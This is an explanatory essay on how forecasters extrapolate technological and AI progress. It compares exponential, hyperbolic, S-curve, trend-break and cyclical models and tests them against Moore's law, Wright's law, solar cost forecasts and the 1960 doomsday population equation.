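# Exponential trends and cyclical patterns in forecasts of technological progress and AI

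## Trends, breaks, ceilings and cycles as ways to continue a curve

Technological forecasters estimate what machines will be able to do, what they will cost and how widely people will use them. Most forecasts start from a series of past measurements and continue it. The best-known series is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) treat test scores, computing power and company revenues in much the same way. Forecasters usually extend the past rate of growth, or name a date or event after which growth will speed up. A smaller group expects technology to advance in recurring waves of boom, slowdown and renewal.

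Forecasters have a few basic shapes to choose from when they continue a curve. Each has a formula based on an assumption about what makes the quantity grow.

### Five shapes

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period. If N is the quantity and t is time, the rule is dN/dt = N/T, where dN/dt is the amount added per unit of time and T is a constant. The solution is N = N₀e^(t/T), which has a constant doubling time of about 0.69 T. Growth follows this rule when whatever already exists produces more of itself in fixed proportion, as savings do at compound interest. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) traces the rule to Thomas Malthus, who assumed a constant gap between birth and death rates. The curve has no upper limit, but it stays finite at every date. According to the forecasting textbook chapter *Time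 series components*, a constant percentage trend suits the early life of a product, and a forecaster should let it taper off later.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the size of the quantity. The rule is dN/dt = N²/C, and its solution is N = C/(tₛ − t). Each doubling takes half the time remaining before the date tₛ, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite span and the formula reaches infinity at tₛ, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Superexponential growth is the broader term for any growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. Hyperbolic growth usually comes from feedback between two quantities. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, for instance, better technology makes people healthier, richer and better educated, and they then improve technology faster.

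Logistic growth, or the S-curve, adds a ceiling K to the exponential rule: dN/dt = (N/T)(1 − N/K). Growth is nearly exponential while N is small compared with K, then slows to zero as N approaches K. The solution is N = K/(e^((tₘ − t)/T) + 1), where tₘ is the inflection point, when N reaches K/2 and the absolute gains per period begin to shrink. Yakovenko credits the rule to Pierre-François Verhulst, who reasoned that a growing population exhausts its resources. The same reasoning applies to a product that runs out of new customers.

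A trend break is a date after which a series grows at a different rate. In logarithms, ln N = α + βt before the break date T₁, and ln N = α + βt + δ(t − T₁) after it, so the slope changes from β to β + δ and the two lines meet at T₁. *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019) uses a model of this form and estimates the break date, with a confidence interval. The formula doesn't include the cause of the break, such as a new method, a new source of money or a law, so a forecaster who predicts a break needs to give a separate reason for it.

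The cycle around a trend comes from the textbook decomposition of a time series, which Linton's *Time Series for Economics and Finance* gives as the sum of a trend, a seasonal part, a cyclical part and an error, for either the series or its logarithm. Without the seasonal part, this gives ln N = a + bt + C(t) + error, where C(t) swings above and below zero. Linton calls the cycle the "more nebulous concept" of the set, because its length is unknown and only roughly regular. In a true cycle, each phase helps to bring about the next. For example, a boom leaves too many factories, and the slump then makes their capacity cheap for new users.

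### Six years of doubling, continued for ten

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 in year 0 and doubles every year until it reaches 64 in year 6. Continuing the curve as an exponential needs no further assumption. For an S-curve, assuming an inflection point in year 12 puts the ceiling near 4,100, and the formula for year t is 4,097/(2^(12 − t) + 1). For the hyperbolic case, Yakovenko changes the minus sign in the logistic rule to a plus, which gives dN/dt = (N/T)(1 + N/B). A series under this rule looks exponential while N is well below B and hyperbolic once N is well above it. If the singularity also falls in year 12, the formula is 4,095/(2^(12 − t) − 1).

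In the trend break, the doubling time drops from twelve months to eight in year 6. In the cycle, the six fast years turn out to be an upswing, followed by four slow years in which the quantity doubles only once, and then by six more fast years.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve | Trend break | Cycle around a trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 65 | 63 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 273 | 241 | 512 | 91 |
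| 10 | 1,024 | 1,365 | 819 | 4,096 | 128 |
| 12 | 4,096 | infinite | 2,049 | 32,768 | 512 |
| 14 | 16,384 | no meaningful value | 3,278 | 262,144 | 2,048 |
| 16 | 65,536 | no meaningful value | 3,856 | 2,097,152 | 8,192 |

In year 6, a series heading for infinity is at 65 and one heading for a plateau is at 63. A measurement error of two per cent would hide the difference. A clean exponential record is therefore very weak evidence against either alternative. Present exponential trends are fully consistent with a model that ends in a singularity, according to *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), but they are just as consistent with a ceiling.

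In year 10 the cyclical column stands at 128, far below the S-curve, and an observer could easily mistake the slump for a plateau. Six years later, a forecast based on that mistake would be too low by a factor of 64. A forecast that extended the growth of the first six years would instead be too high by a factor of eight, because six years of data cannot reveal a ten-year cycle, and the trend through the whole cycle is seven doublings a decade, not the ten those years suggest. Linton asks more generally whether anyone can distinguish a trend from a long cycle, and answers that it takes further modelling assumptions.

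### The vertical axis

On an ordinary chart, an exponential looks nearly flat and then rises steeply towards the end, wherever the chart ends, because each doubling adds about as much as all the earlier ones combined. A logarithmic scale removes this apparent turning point by showing equal multiples as equal distances, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 32 to 64. Taking logarithms turns N = N₀e^(t/T) into ln N = ln N₀ + t/T, a straight line with slope 1/T.

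The other shapes depart from that line in recognisable ways. A hyperbola bends upward, a trend break puts a kink in the line, and a cycle moves above and below it. An S-curve starts to bend down well before its inflection point, where its percentage growth has fallen to half the starting rate. To test for a hyperbola, Yakovenko recommends plotting 1/N, which falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. None of this helps much early on, because small differences are hard to see. On a logarithmic chart ten centimetres tall that runs from 1 to 100, the values 63 and 65 are less than a millimetre apart.

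The shape of the curve also depends on which quantity the forecaster plots. Suppose the cost of a computation halves every year, from $64 to $1 over six years. A chart of cost drops steeply and then seems to level out, because the first year saves $32 and the last saves $1. A chart of computations per dollar, from the same figures, rises slowly at first and then steeply. If use doubles each time the price halves, a chart of revenue stays flat.

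Test scores have a ceiling of 100%, so they will produce an S-curve however the underlying ability grows. If a system's odds of answering a question correctly start at 1 to 64 and double every year, they reach 64 to 1 after twelve years, and its score rises from 1.5% to 98.5%. The odds grow exponentially throughout, but the score follows an S-curve, with its largest gains around the middle, where it rises from 33% to 50% to 67% in two years.

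METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete because, as *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) recounts, accuracy cannot show whether growth is exponential. Task length has grown exponentially, while a score that combines many tests rises in a straight line in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The two results need not conflict. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* takes the logarithm of METR's measure to put it on a roughly linear scale. But equal steps on a logarithmic scale are not necessarily equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found the step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier for AI systems than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

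Investment raises a further difficulty because it is a flow of money, and what it buys can accumulate. If annual spending on a technology runs 10, 20, 40, 20, 10, spending goes through a boom and a bust, but the running total of 10, 30, 70, 90, 100 keeps rising in an S-curve.

### What goes up and down in a cycle

Economists who study business cycles have long distinguished the classical cycle, in which the level of output rises and falls, from the growth cycle, in which output moves above and below its trend. In *Business Cycle Dynamics in OECD Countries*, Cotis and Coppel (2005) studied twelve industrial economies over 35 years and found too few falls in the level of output to draw firm conclusions about their size and length, so they worked mainly with growth cycles.

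A fall in the level should be rarer still in technology. A design that engineers have published and manufacturers know how to build is not lost when orders stop. The level could drop if the records, skills and factories were all lost, but that seldom happens. Anyone who calls technological progress cyclical is therefore nearly always referring to its growth rate, its funding or people's expectations of it, rather than its level. The cyclical column of the table shows four years of slow growth and no decline.

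A cycle in the growth rate is hard to establish because the analyst must first decide what the trend is, and Cotis and Coppel called the choice of method for estimating it "highly judgemental". They used a filter that keeps swings lasting between 6 and 32 quarters, limits they had to set in advance. The filter gives no values for the last twelve quarters of a series, so they extended their data with official projections. The same problem arises in judging whether AI is now running above or below its trend, because recent data alone cannot separate trend from cycle, and a filter of this kind needs a forecast to do so. The cycles Cotis and Coppel found were also irregular, with upturns and downturns lasting from a year and a half to three and a half years.

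Funding and expectations can swing much more than the technology does. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* lists ways the present AI boom might end, including a flip of the financial markets "from manic to depressive" and public disillusionment with unmet promises. War or political instability could turn the markets even if the technology had not reached a limit. The term "AI winter" likewise refers to a sharp fall in funding and interest after a boom, and research can continue through one. Funding and technology still affect each other after a delay, since disappointed investors cut budgets and smaller budgets may slow the work a few years later. But a crash in AI shares would not by itself refute a forecast of steady gains in capability, because the two could happen together.

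### Views of history behind the choice of curve

If the data fit several futures, forecasters must choose among them on other grounds. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that these grounds are mostly beliefs about history. They sort participants in the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They say the two camps disagree on three questions that technical knowledge of present systems does not settle: whether a non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technology follows in the long run.

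The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1983 that the coming of a technological singularity was more certain than the processes that would produce it, and that those processes were "not important". Such a forecast does not depend on engineering details. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the S-curve specialist Theodore Modis disagree about whether the same history is an exponential or the middle of an S-curve. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set aside such historical arguments in 2014 and relied on polls of experts. Fisher and Severini suspect that many respondents already held the views in question, because about 68% came from conferences that the pollsters had organised, but they do not show that this affected the result.

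One way to compare beliefs about the path of technology is to set the growth of bottlenecks (B) against the growth of innovations (I). If bottlenecks grow faster (B > I), each new idea takes more time and effort than the last, and the world stagnates. If the two grow at the same rate (B = I), progress holds steady. If innovations grow faster (B < I), each one makes the next easier, and the result is a singularity. A 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gives some support to the case for stagnation, finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

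Fisher and Severini discuss oscillation only briefly. They allow that technology might alternate between exponential and slower, logarithmic phases, expect a steady state to include periods of both speeding up and slowing down, and add that none of the three worlds need be permanent. But they don't offer a mechanism by which stagnation would bring on the next burst of innovation. Their scheme is also loose in placing Kurzweil's constant exponential growth in the singularity world, since growth at a constant percentage never reaches a singularity.

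*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, supports Fisher and Severini's main claim. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AI will match human abilities across most work. The review is a synthesis, not an experiment, and language models drafted most of its text under human direction and checking. It also counts against the stronger version of the thesis, because some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions, and Sarma and colleagues say that trends in computing power and investment have real predictive value for the near term. On this evidence, I think Fisher and Severini's argument goes too far only if it is extended to forecasts of two or three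 years, which can be checked against events.

 

Sarma and colleagues add that the field lacks a collection of forecasts whose target dates have passed and whose accuracy is known. Older technology forecasts, which used the same few curves, are the nearest substitute.

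## Moore's law and the record of steady exponential forecasts

Moore's law began in 1965, when Gordon Moore, a chemist who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, forecast how many components a chip would hold by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five data points, from 1959 to 1964, and extended it. Researchers have since applied the same method to dozens of other technologies and measured how quickly its errors grow.

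### The forecasts of 1965 and 1975

*Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (Moore, 1965) is mainly about cost. Each component gets cheaper as a manufacturer fits more of them on a chip, until so many chips come out faulty that the saving disappears. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore observed that this number had doubled roughly every year and saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. He projected that it would reach 1,000 in 1970, with each component at a tenth of its 1965 cost, and 65,000 in 1975.

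The doubling held, by Moore's own later account. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth into its causes. The number of components on a chip had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or about 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", mainly designers wasting less of the chip's surface on insulation and wiring.

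Moore expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer. But designers had almost run out of wasted surface, and he expected clever design to contribute only one more factor of four. He therefore forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to two years by the end of the decade. His figures support this, since a factor of 640 in 16 years is one doubling every 21 months. Unlike many forecasts of a trend break, his gave a cause that others could check. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*, the two-year version held for some 40 years, and Moore denied ever having said 18 months, a figure people often attribute to him.

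### What kept the doubling going

Chip makers worked hard to keep pace with Moore's law. Engineers came to treat it as a target, as the Computer History Museum recounts, and from the 1990s the industry published shared roadmaps, so suppliers of machines and materials knew years ahead what line widths their customers would want. When one chip technology neared its limits, engineers moved to another, which is why some forecasters see the long exponential trend as a chain of S-curves. Moore's law is a poor test of extrapolation by itself, because the industry adopted the forecast as its plan and so helped make it come true.

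*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of the study, objects to the word "harder". It argues that after 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense as in 1970, so the next doubling adds far more density than the first did, and it would be odd if it took no more people.

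The objection is fair as a matter of terminology, but it doesn't change what the estimate means for a forecaster. If the number of researchers rose 18-fold over 25 doublings, each doubling needed on average about 12% more researchers than the one before. Density grew exponentially while the research workforce also grew exponentially, though much more slowly. Had the workforce stopped growing, the doublings would presumably have come further and further apart. Anyone who extends such a trend is also forecasting, usually without saying so, that someone will keep paying for the growing research effort behind it.

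Intel's *Press Kit* quotes Ann Kelleher, who ran the company's technology development, as confident that Intel will maintain Moore's law "for the next decade or longer". She was writing in 2022, for the transistor's 75th anniversary, so her forecast covers 2025 and 2026. Intel has an obvious interest in the claim, which relies on packaging and architecture as well as on smaller transistors. Packaging joins several chips in one housing, so the number of components per package can keep doubling after growth in the number per chip has slowed. Whether Moore's law still holds in 2026 therefore depends partly on whether one counts components per package or per chip. Moore allowed for this in 1965, when he wrote that it might prove cheaper to build large systems from smaller units, packaged separately and then connected.

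### Wright's law

Wright's law, a rival to Moore's law, is named after the engineer Theodore Wright, who published a study of aeroplane costs in 1936. Under Wright's law, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles. If X is cumulative production and C is the unit cost, then C = aX^(−w), so each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). The usual explanation is that people learn by making things. Under the general form of Moore's law that forecasters use, cost simply falls by a constant percentage a year.

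Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast when cumulative production grows exponentially. Substituting X = X₀e^(gt) into Wright's formula gives a cost equal to a constant times e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a yearly rate of wg. For example, if each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20% and production doubles every three years, cost falls by about 7% a year. A chart of cost against time then can't show which law applies.

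The two laws give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. If the doubling time in this example drops to 18 months, the yearly fall in cost rises to about 14% under Wright's law but stays at 7% under Moore's law. If factories instead settle at a constant yearly output, each doubling of total production takes longer than the last, so Wright's law predicts slower progress. Governments that subsidise a young technology to make it cheaper are in effect assuming that Wright's law holds.

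*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared Moore's law with Wright's law on 51 products and technologies and found Wright's only slightly better. The two laws gave similar forecasts because production had mostly grown along a smooth exponential. An earlier comparison by Stephan Alberth, which the paper cites, had found Wright's law far better. Lafond and colleagues also tested Wright's law using the true figures for later production, as is usual in such tests. A forecaster at the time would have had to guess those figures, so the near tie favours Moore's law for ordinary forecasts to a given date.

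Another problem is that falling costs may cause production to rise as well as result from it, because lower prices attract more buyers. Lafond and colleagues also cite work by Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee on technologies that improved considerably before anyone produced them in quantity, which learning by making cannot explain.

### Testing the laws on old data

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran the first large test of these rules. They collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with records of 10 to 39 years. For each technology, they fitted each rule to the data before a chosen year, forecast the later years and compared the forecasts with what had happened, a method called hindcasting. This is a stricter test than fitting a curve to the whole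 record, since a rule with enough adjustable parameters can fit any data.

The study compared six rules. One combined Wright's law with Moore's and fitted past data well, but it forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. Of the other five, Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. A rule based only on the current year's production made worse short-range forecasts. When error was measured on a logarithmic scale, the square root of the typical error rose by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead.

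Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules. Beer, sodium and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. A forecaster therefore gains much more from knowing how erratic a technology has been than from choosing between Moore's law and Wright's law.

Transistor counts have also matched a forecast based on Moore's law, though over a short period. Zhang and colleagues fitted the law to the transistor counts of processors from 1970 to 2014, and all the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell inside the range they had forecast, according to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation.

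### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, work out in advance how large forecast errors should be. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift. Each year y changes by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock with mean zero and variance σ². Shocks are permanent in this model. If a shortage of materials raises the cost one year, the next year starts from that higher cost, and the cost does not tend to return to its old trend line.

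The forecaster doesn't know μ and estimates it as the average of the last m yearly changes. Each change has variance σ², so their average has variance σ²/m. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster starts from today's y and adds the estimated drift τ times. The result can go wrong in two ways:

- The estimated drift is off by some amount, and the forecast repeats the mistake τ times. This contributes a variance of τ² × σ²/m.
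- New shocks arrive in each of the τ years and add up. This contributes τ × σ².

Past shocks cause error in the estimated trend, and future shocks add further error to the forecast. If shocks are independent, the variances of these two errors add, so a forecast τ years ahead based on m years of data has an error variance of σ²(τ + τ²/m), where σ² is the variance of the yearly shocks. The two parts are equal when τ = m. When the forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back, most of the error comes from not knowing the trend. Many AI trends have records of only a few years, so forecasts of them pass this point only a few years ahead.

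Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on just six years of prices (m = 5) to get as many trials as possible, and made 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's own recent volatility so that they could pool technologies as different as transistors and polystyrene. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. This is because a year of unusually fast improvement tends to follow another, and such runs move a price further from its trend than independent shocks do.

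To correct for this, they let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year, and found that θ = 0.63 reproduced the errors at nearly every forecast distance. Because they chose that value to match the errors, the width of their bands is partly fitted, not purely predicted. Averaging θ over the individual price records gives 0.25, which the tests reject as too small. Still, a single value had to match the errors at twenty distances at once, and it could easily have failed to do so.

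Solar modules, for example, cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. From 33 yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a σ of 0.15. For 2030, τ is 17 and the central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or $0.15. The variance is 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33) = 0.58, so the standard deviation is 0.76. On a logarithmic scale, two standard deviations mean multiplying or dividing by e^1.52, about 4.6, so the band runs from $0.03 to $0.69. The last column of the table uses the correction for runs of luck, which this calculation omits.

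| Year | Central forecast, 2013 dollars per watt | Band with independent shocks | Band with θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.50 | 0.24 to 1.02 | 0.19 to 1.28 |
| 2023 | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.89 | 0.07 to 1.29 |
| 2030 | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.02 to 1.18 |

The correction raises the chance that modules cost more in 2030 than in 2013 from about 1% to 5%, the figure Farmer and Lafond report. The bands are wide even though this is one of the steadiest trends in the energy business, and a shorter record makes them wider. With five yearly changes instead of 33, and the same drift and σ, the factor rises from 4.6 to 13 before the correction.

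Progress in the sample was also slightly slower on average than forecast at horizons beyond about eleven years. Farmer and Lafond warn that few records are long enough to test this, but one would expect such a shortfall if some exponential trends were starting to slow.

### Solar forecasts that expected a plateau

Official forecasts of solar power erred in the opposite direction. The International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* projects how much solar capacity the world will add. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares these projections with actual additions. Successive editions projected that yearly additions would level off near their latest level or even fall, and each time the world installed more than projected.

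Even one of the agency's more optimistic scenarios assumed that solar's growth would slow sharply. In the 2014 scenario, solar panels supply 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, compared with 11% in an earlier edition. Electricity took about 40% of the world's primary energy, so that share was roughly 6% of all energy. Solar supplied 0.22% at the time. To reach 6% by 2050, it needed to grow by about 13% a year, whereas Farmer and Lafond put its actual growth over the previous thirty years at 42.5% a year.

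Forecasts of cost have also been too pessimistic. In 2021 Meng and colleagues compared expert judgements with forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, costs fell faster than nearly all the forecasts from both experts and formulas had predicted. But experts are sometimes too optimistic. For several decades, forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three.

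Simply extending the solar curve did not work either. Farmer and Lafond did this as an illustration, cautioning that production strays from an exponential more readily than cost does, and got solar supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027. That date is now a year away, and solar is still far below 20%. The agency was right that growth of 42.5% a year could not last, but it wrongly expected the slowdown almost immediately in edition after edition, when nothing in the record showed that one had begun.

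### Which technologies the tests leave out

A sceptic can object that these tests prove little, because people keep records of technologies that succeed. Moore's law is famous because it lasted, and few people remember the exponential trends that ended after five years.

The objection that the researchers picked famous cases is weak. Nagy and colleagues took every technology for which they could find suitable data, and most are obscure. The list that Farmer and Lafond used includes milk, neoprene rubber, sodium chlorate and titanium sponge, and its rates of progress range from about 1% a year for carbon black to 57% for DNA sequencing. To check whether a few technologies were driving the result, Farmer and Lafond removed a random half of them, 10,000 times, and the errors grew in the same way. Looking beyond costs, Magee and colleagues found exponential improvement in 28 areas of technology,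 using 71 measures of performance, according to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017). However, fitting a curve to past data is an easier test than forecasting.

The objection that the studies picked survivors is stronger. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and production, which excludes any product that failed before its tenth year. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had not clearly become cheaper, among them crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear power, whose cost had risen. They judged this on each technology's whole record, including the years the forecasts were meant to predict. A forecaster in 1975 could not have known that nuclear power would be excluded. Dropping random halves of the remaining 53 does not correct this bias, because the 13 are already gone.

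The method doesn't assume progress. It forecasts a further rise for a price that has drifted upwards, and roughly no change for one like coal's, which has fluctuated without a trend for 150 years. The selection of technologies therefore matters most when forecasting young ones. If a technology has already become cheaper for twenty or thirty years, the 53 technologies are a reasonable comparison and the error bands can be trusted to some extent. The bands are probably too narrow for a technology that has become cheaper for only five years, because the sample leaves out most of the technologies that did so and then stalled.

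The tests also provide little evidence about the very long run. Few of the records cover more than 40 years, and the main results stop at forecasts 20 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond cite studies by William Nordhaus and by Nagy and colleagues that found superexponential improvement in computing over much longer spans. A constant doubling time may therefore be a good approximation only for periods of about 50 years or less.

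## The 1960 doomsday equation and later forecasts of a growth singularity

The American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the whole history of human thought, a much longer record than Moore's, and assumed that thought would keep speeding up. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1904 he had derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal output. His essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, finished in January 1909 and included in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, works out dates. Later forecasters fitted equations to population and economic output instead, and several of their dates also fall in the first half of this century.

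### Henry Adams's law of squares

Adams divided history into phases, each with its own way of thinking, and borrowed a "law of squares" from electricity. Under this law, thought moves in each phase at the square of its previous speed, and each phase lasts the square root of its predecessor's length in years. He began the Mechanical Phase in 1600, with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes. If it ended in 1900, it lasted 300 years, and the Religious Phase before it lasted 300², or 90,000, years. An Electric Phase of √300 years, which he rounded to seventeen and a half, would run to 1917. An Ethereal Phase of about four years would then bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

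The date of 2025 that Fisher and Severini give comes from a variant in which the Mechanical Phase lasts a century longer and ends in 2000. The next two phases then last √400 = 20 years and √20 ≈ 4.5 years.

The method fails because its result depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years are about 109,600 days, and the square root of that is 331 days, so counting in days shortens the Electric Phase from seventeen years to eleven months. The square roots also don't lead to an end date. Counted in years, the phases shrink towards a length of one year but continue forever, and Adams reached an end only because he named no phase after the Ethereal. He didn't insist on the result. He left the proper formula to physicists, and thought that either a long stationary period or human control of "cosmic forces on a cosmic scale" might follow.

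### Twenty-four estimates of world population

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) gave a formula that anyone could check against data in *Doomsday*, published in *Science*. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They started from the logistic curve, which fits populations that compete for food, such as fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. But people can talk and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural hazards, and its growth rate would then rise with its size.

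In their equation the growth rate per head is a₀N^(1/k), where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants to estimate from data. This gives

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k),

and the solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K is another constant. At the date t₀, which they called "doomsday", the population becomes infinite.

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that seemed to copy another. A least-squares fit gave t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and k = 0.99. The fitted formula is therefore

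N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The equation's typical error on the 24 estimates was about 7%. Since k is almost exactly 1, the equation is very nearly the simple hyperbola. The paper gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the time remaining, but its equation implies 0.503. The fraction .87 in t₀ puts doomsday in mid-November. Yakovenko points out that the exact day, 13 November, was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the economist David Roodman suspects that von Foerster and his two coauthors first chose t₀ somewhat informally, since such a curve was hard to fit with a slide rule.

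Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that the same equation, applied to the data of their day, would have let Charlemagne predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Their own task looked misleadingly easy because they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond the last data point. By the formula, population had doubled fewer than five times between the year 1 and 1958, but it had to double infinitely many times in the 69 years left. On their chart, which used a logarithmic axis for the time remaining, the stretch from 69 years to one year is longer than the stretch covering all their data.

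Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot didn't expect an infinite population. Their subtitle makes that outcome conditional on growth continuing as before, and the paper was partly a contribution to the argument over birth control. They wrote that technology had always kept up with population growth, so our descendants would not starve but "be squeezed to death". They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold family size just above two children.

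### When population left the curve

As of October 2026, the doomsday date predicted by the equation is five weeks away, and the world has a little over eight billion people. The table compares the formula's mid-year values with the actual population, in rounded figures.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
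| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 | 29% |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 | 72% |

For three decades after the paper appeared, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. The prediction overtook the actual population in about 1993, and by 2000 the actual population was 12% lower. The growth rate had diverged from the formula earlier. It peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell, while the formula's rate kept rising and passed 2% in 1977. Anyone who compared only the population totals would have noticed the divergence more than fifteen years late, because the fast growth of the 1960s had pushed the population so far above the prediction that the gap didn't close until the 1990s.

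### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that larger populations grow faster but described the reason only loosely. The economist Simon Kuznets suggested one in the same year: a larger population contains more geniuses, and everyone can use what they discover. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built this into a model of growth, which Roodman summarises. In its simplest form it has three parts:

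- Output depends on technology A and population P, on a fixed amount of land: Y = AP^α, with α below 1. Doubling the number of farmers on the same fields less than doubles the harvest.
- Income per person stays at subsistence, as Malthus argued, because any surplus feeds more children. With Y/P constant, P^(1 − α) rises in proportion to A, so better technology leads to more people.
- Each person has the same small chance of a useful idea. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to P.

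Together these make the growth rate of population proportional to population, so dP/dt = cP² for some constant c, and the solution is the hyperbola. Kremer fitted a more general version, with a growth rate proportional to P^B, to population estimates from a million years ago to 1960. He found B = 1.22 (standard error 0.11), not far from the value of about 1 that von Foerster and colleagues had found.

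The loop need not end in a singularity. Ronald Lee had published a similar model in 1988, in which growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology. In his model, growth can speed up without limit, yet population stays finite at every date. Whether population reaches infinity at a finite date depends on a detail of the equations that is hard to settle with rough estimates of ancient populations.

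Kremer also tested the idea behind the model by comparing five regions that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 BCE. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by initial population, according to Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Two rankings of five regions would match by chance only once in 120 times, so the result is more than anecdotal evidence. But larger regions also tend to have more plants and animals to domesticate, which might explain both their populations and their technology.

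Falling birth rates broke the loop. From about 1880, families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, a change that demographers call the demographic transition. More output then made people richer and better educated instead of increasing their number. The rest of the world followed, and the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. That is most of the way to the level that von Foerster and colleagues had wanted a "peoplo-stat" to achieve.

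The economist Oded Galor, whose work Roodman cites, thinks that technology caused much of the fall in birth rates. Better technology raised the demand for skilled workers, so parents had fewer children and spent more on educating each. If he is right, growth helped cause its own slowdown, as one phase of a cycle leads to the next. But this account describes only half of a cycle, since it gives no reason for the slowdown to raise birth rates again.

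### A population peak in place of the singularity

Yakovenko refitted the curve in 2025 with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that no single hyperbola fits the whole record. Until about 1700, population followed a slower curve. Had that curve continued, the world would have only about 0.8 billion people today, and the singularity would come in 3130. Around 1693 the pace of growth quadrupled, and from then until 2000 the data follow a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels.

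The forecast date of the singularity has therefore moved by only about three years since 1960. But the newer estimates do not support the claim about earlier monarchs. They place both Charlemagne and Elizabeth I in the period of slower growth, and extending that period's curve would have given them a date about 1,100 years too late. The forecast appeared stable over many centuries because one formula had been fitted to two periods with different growth curves.

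After 2000 the population falls below the hyperbola. Yakovenko deals with this by replacing the time remaining, 2030 − t, with a quantity that cannot reach zero:

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²), with C = 263 billion person-years.

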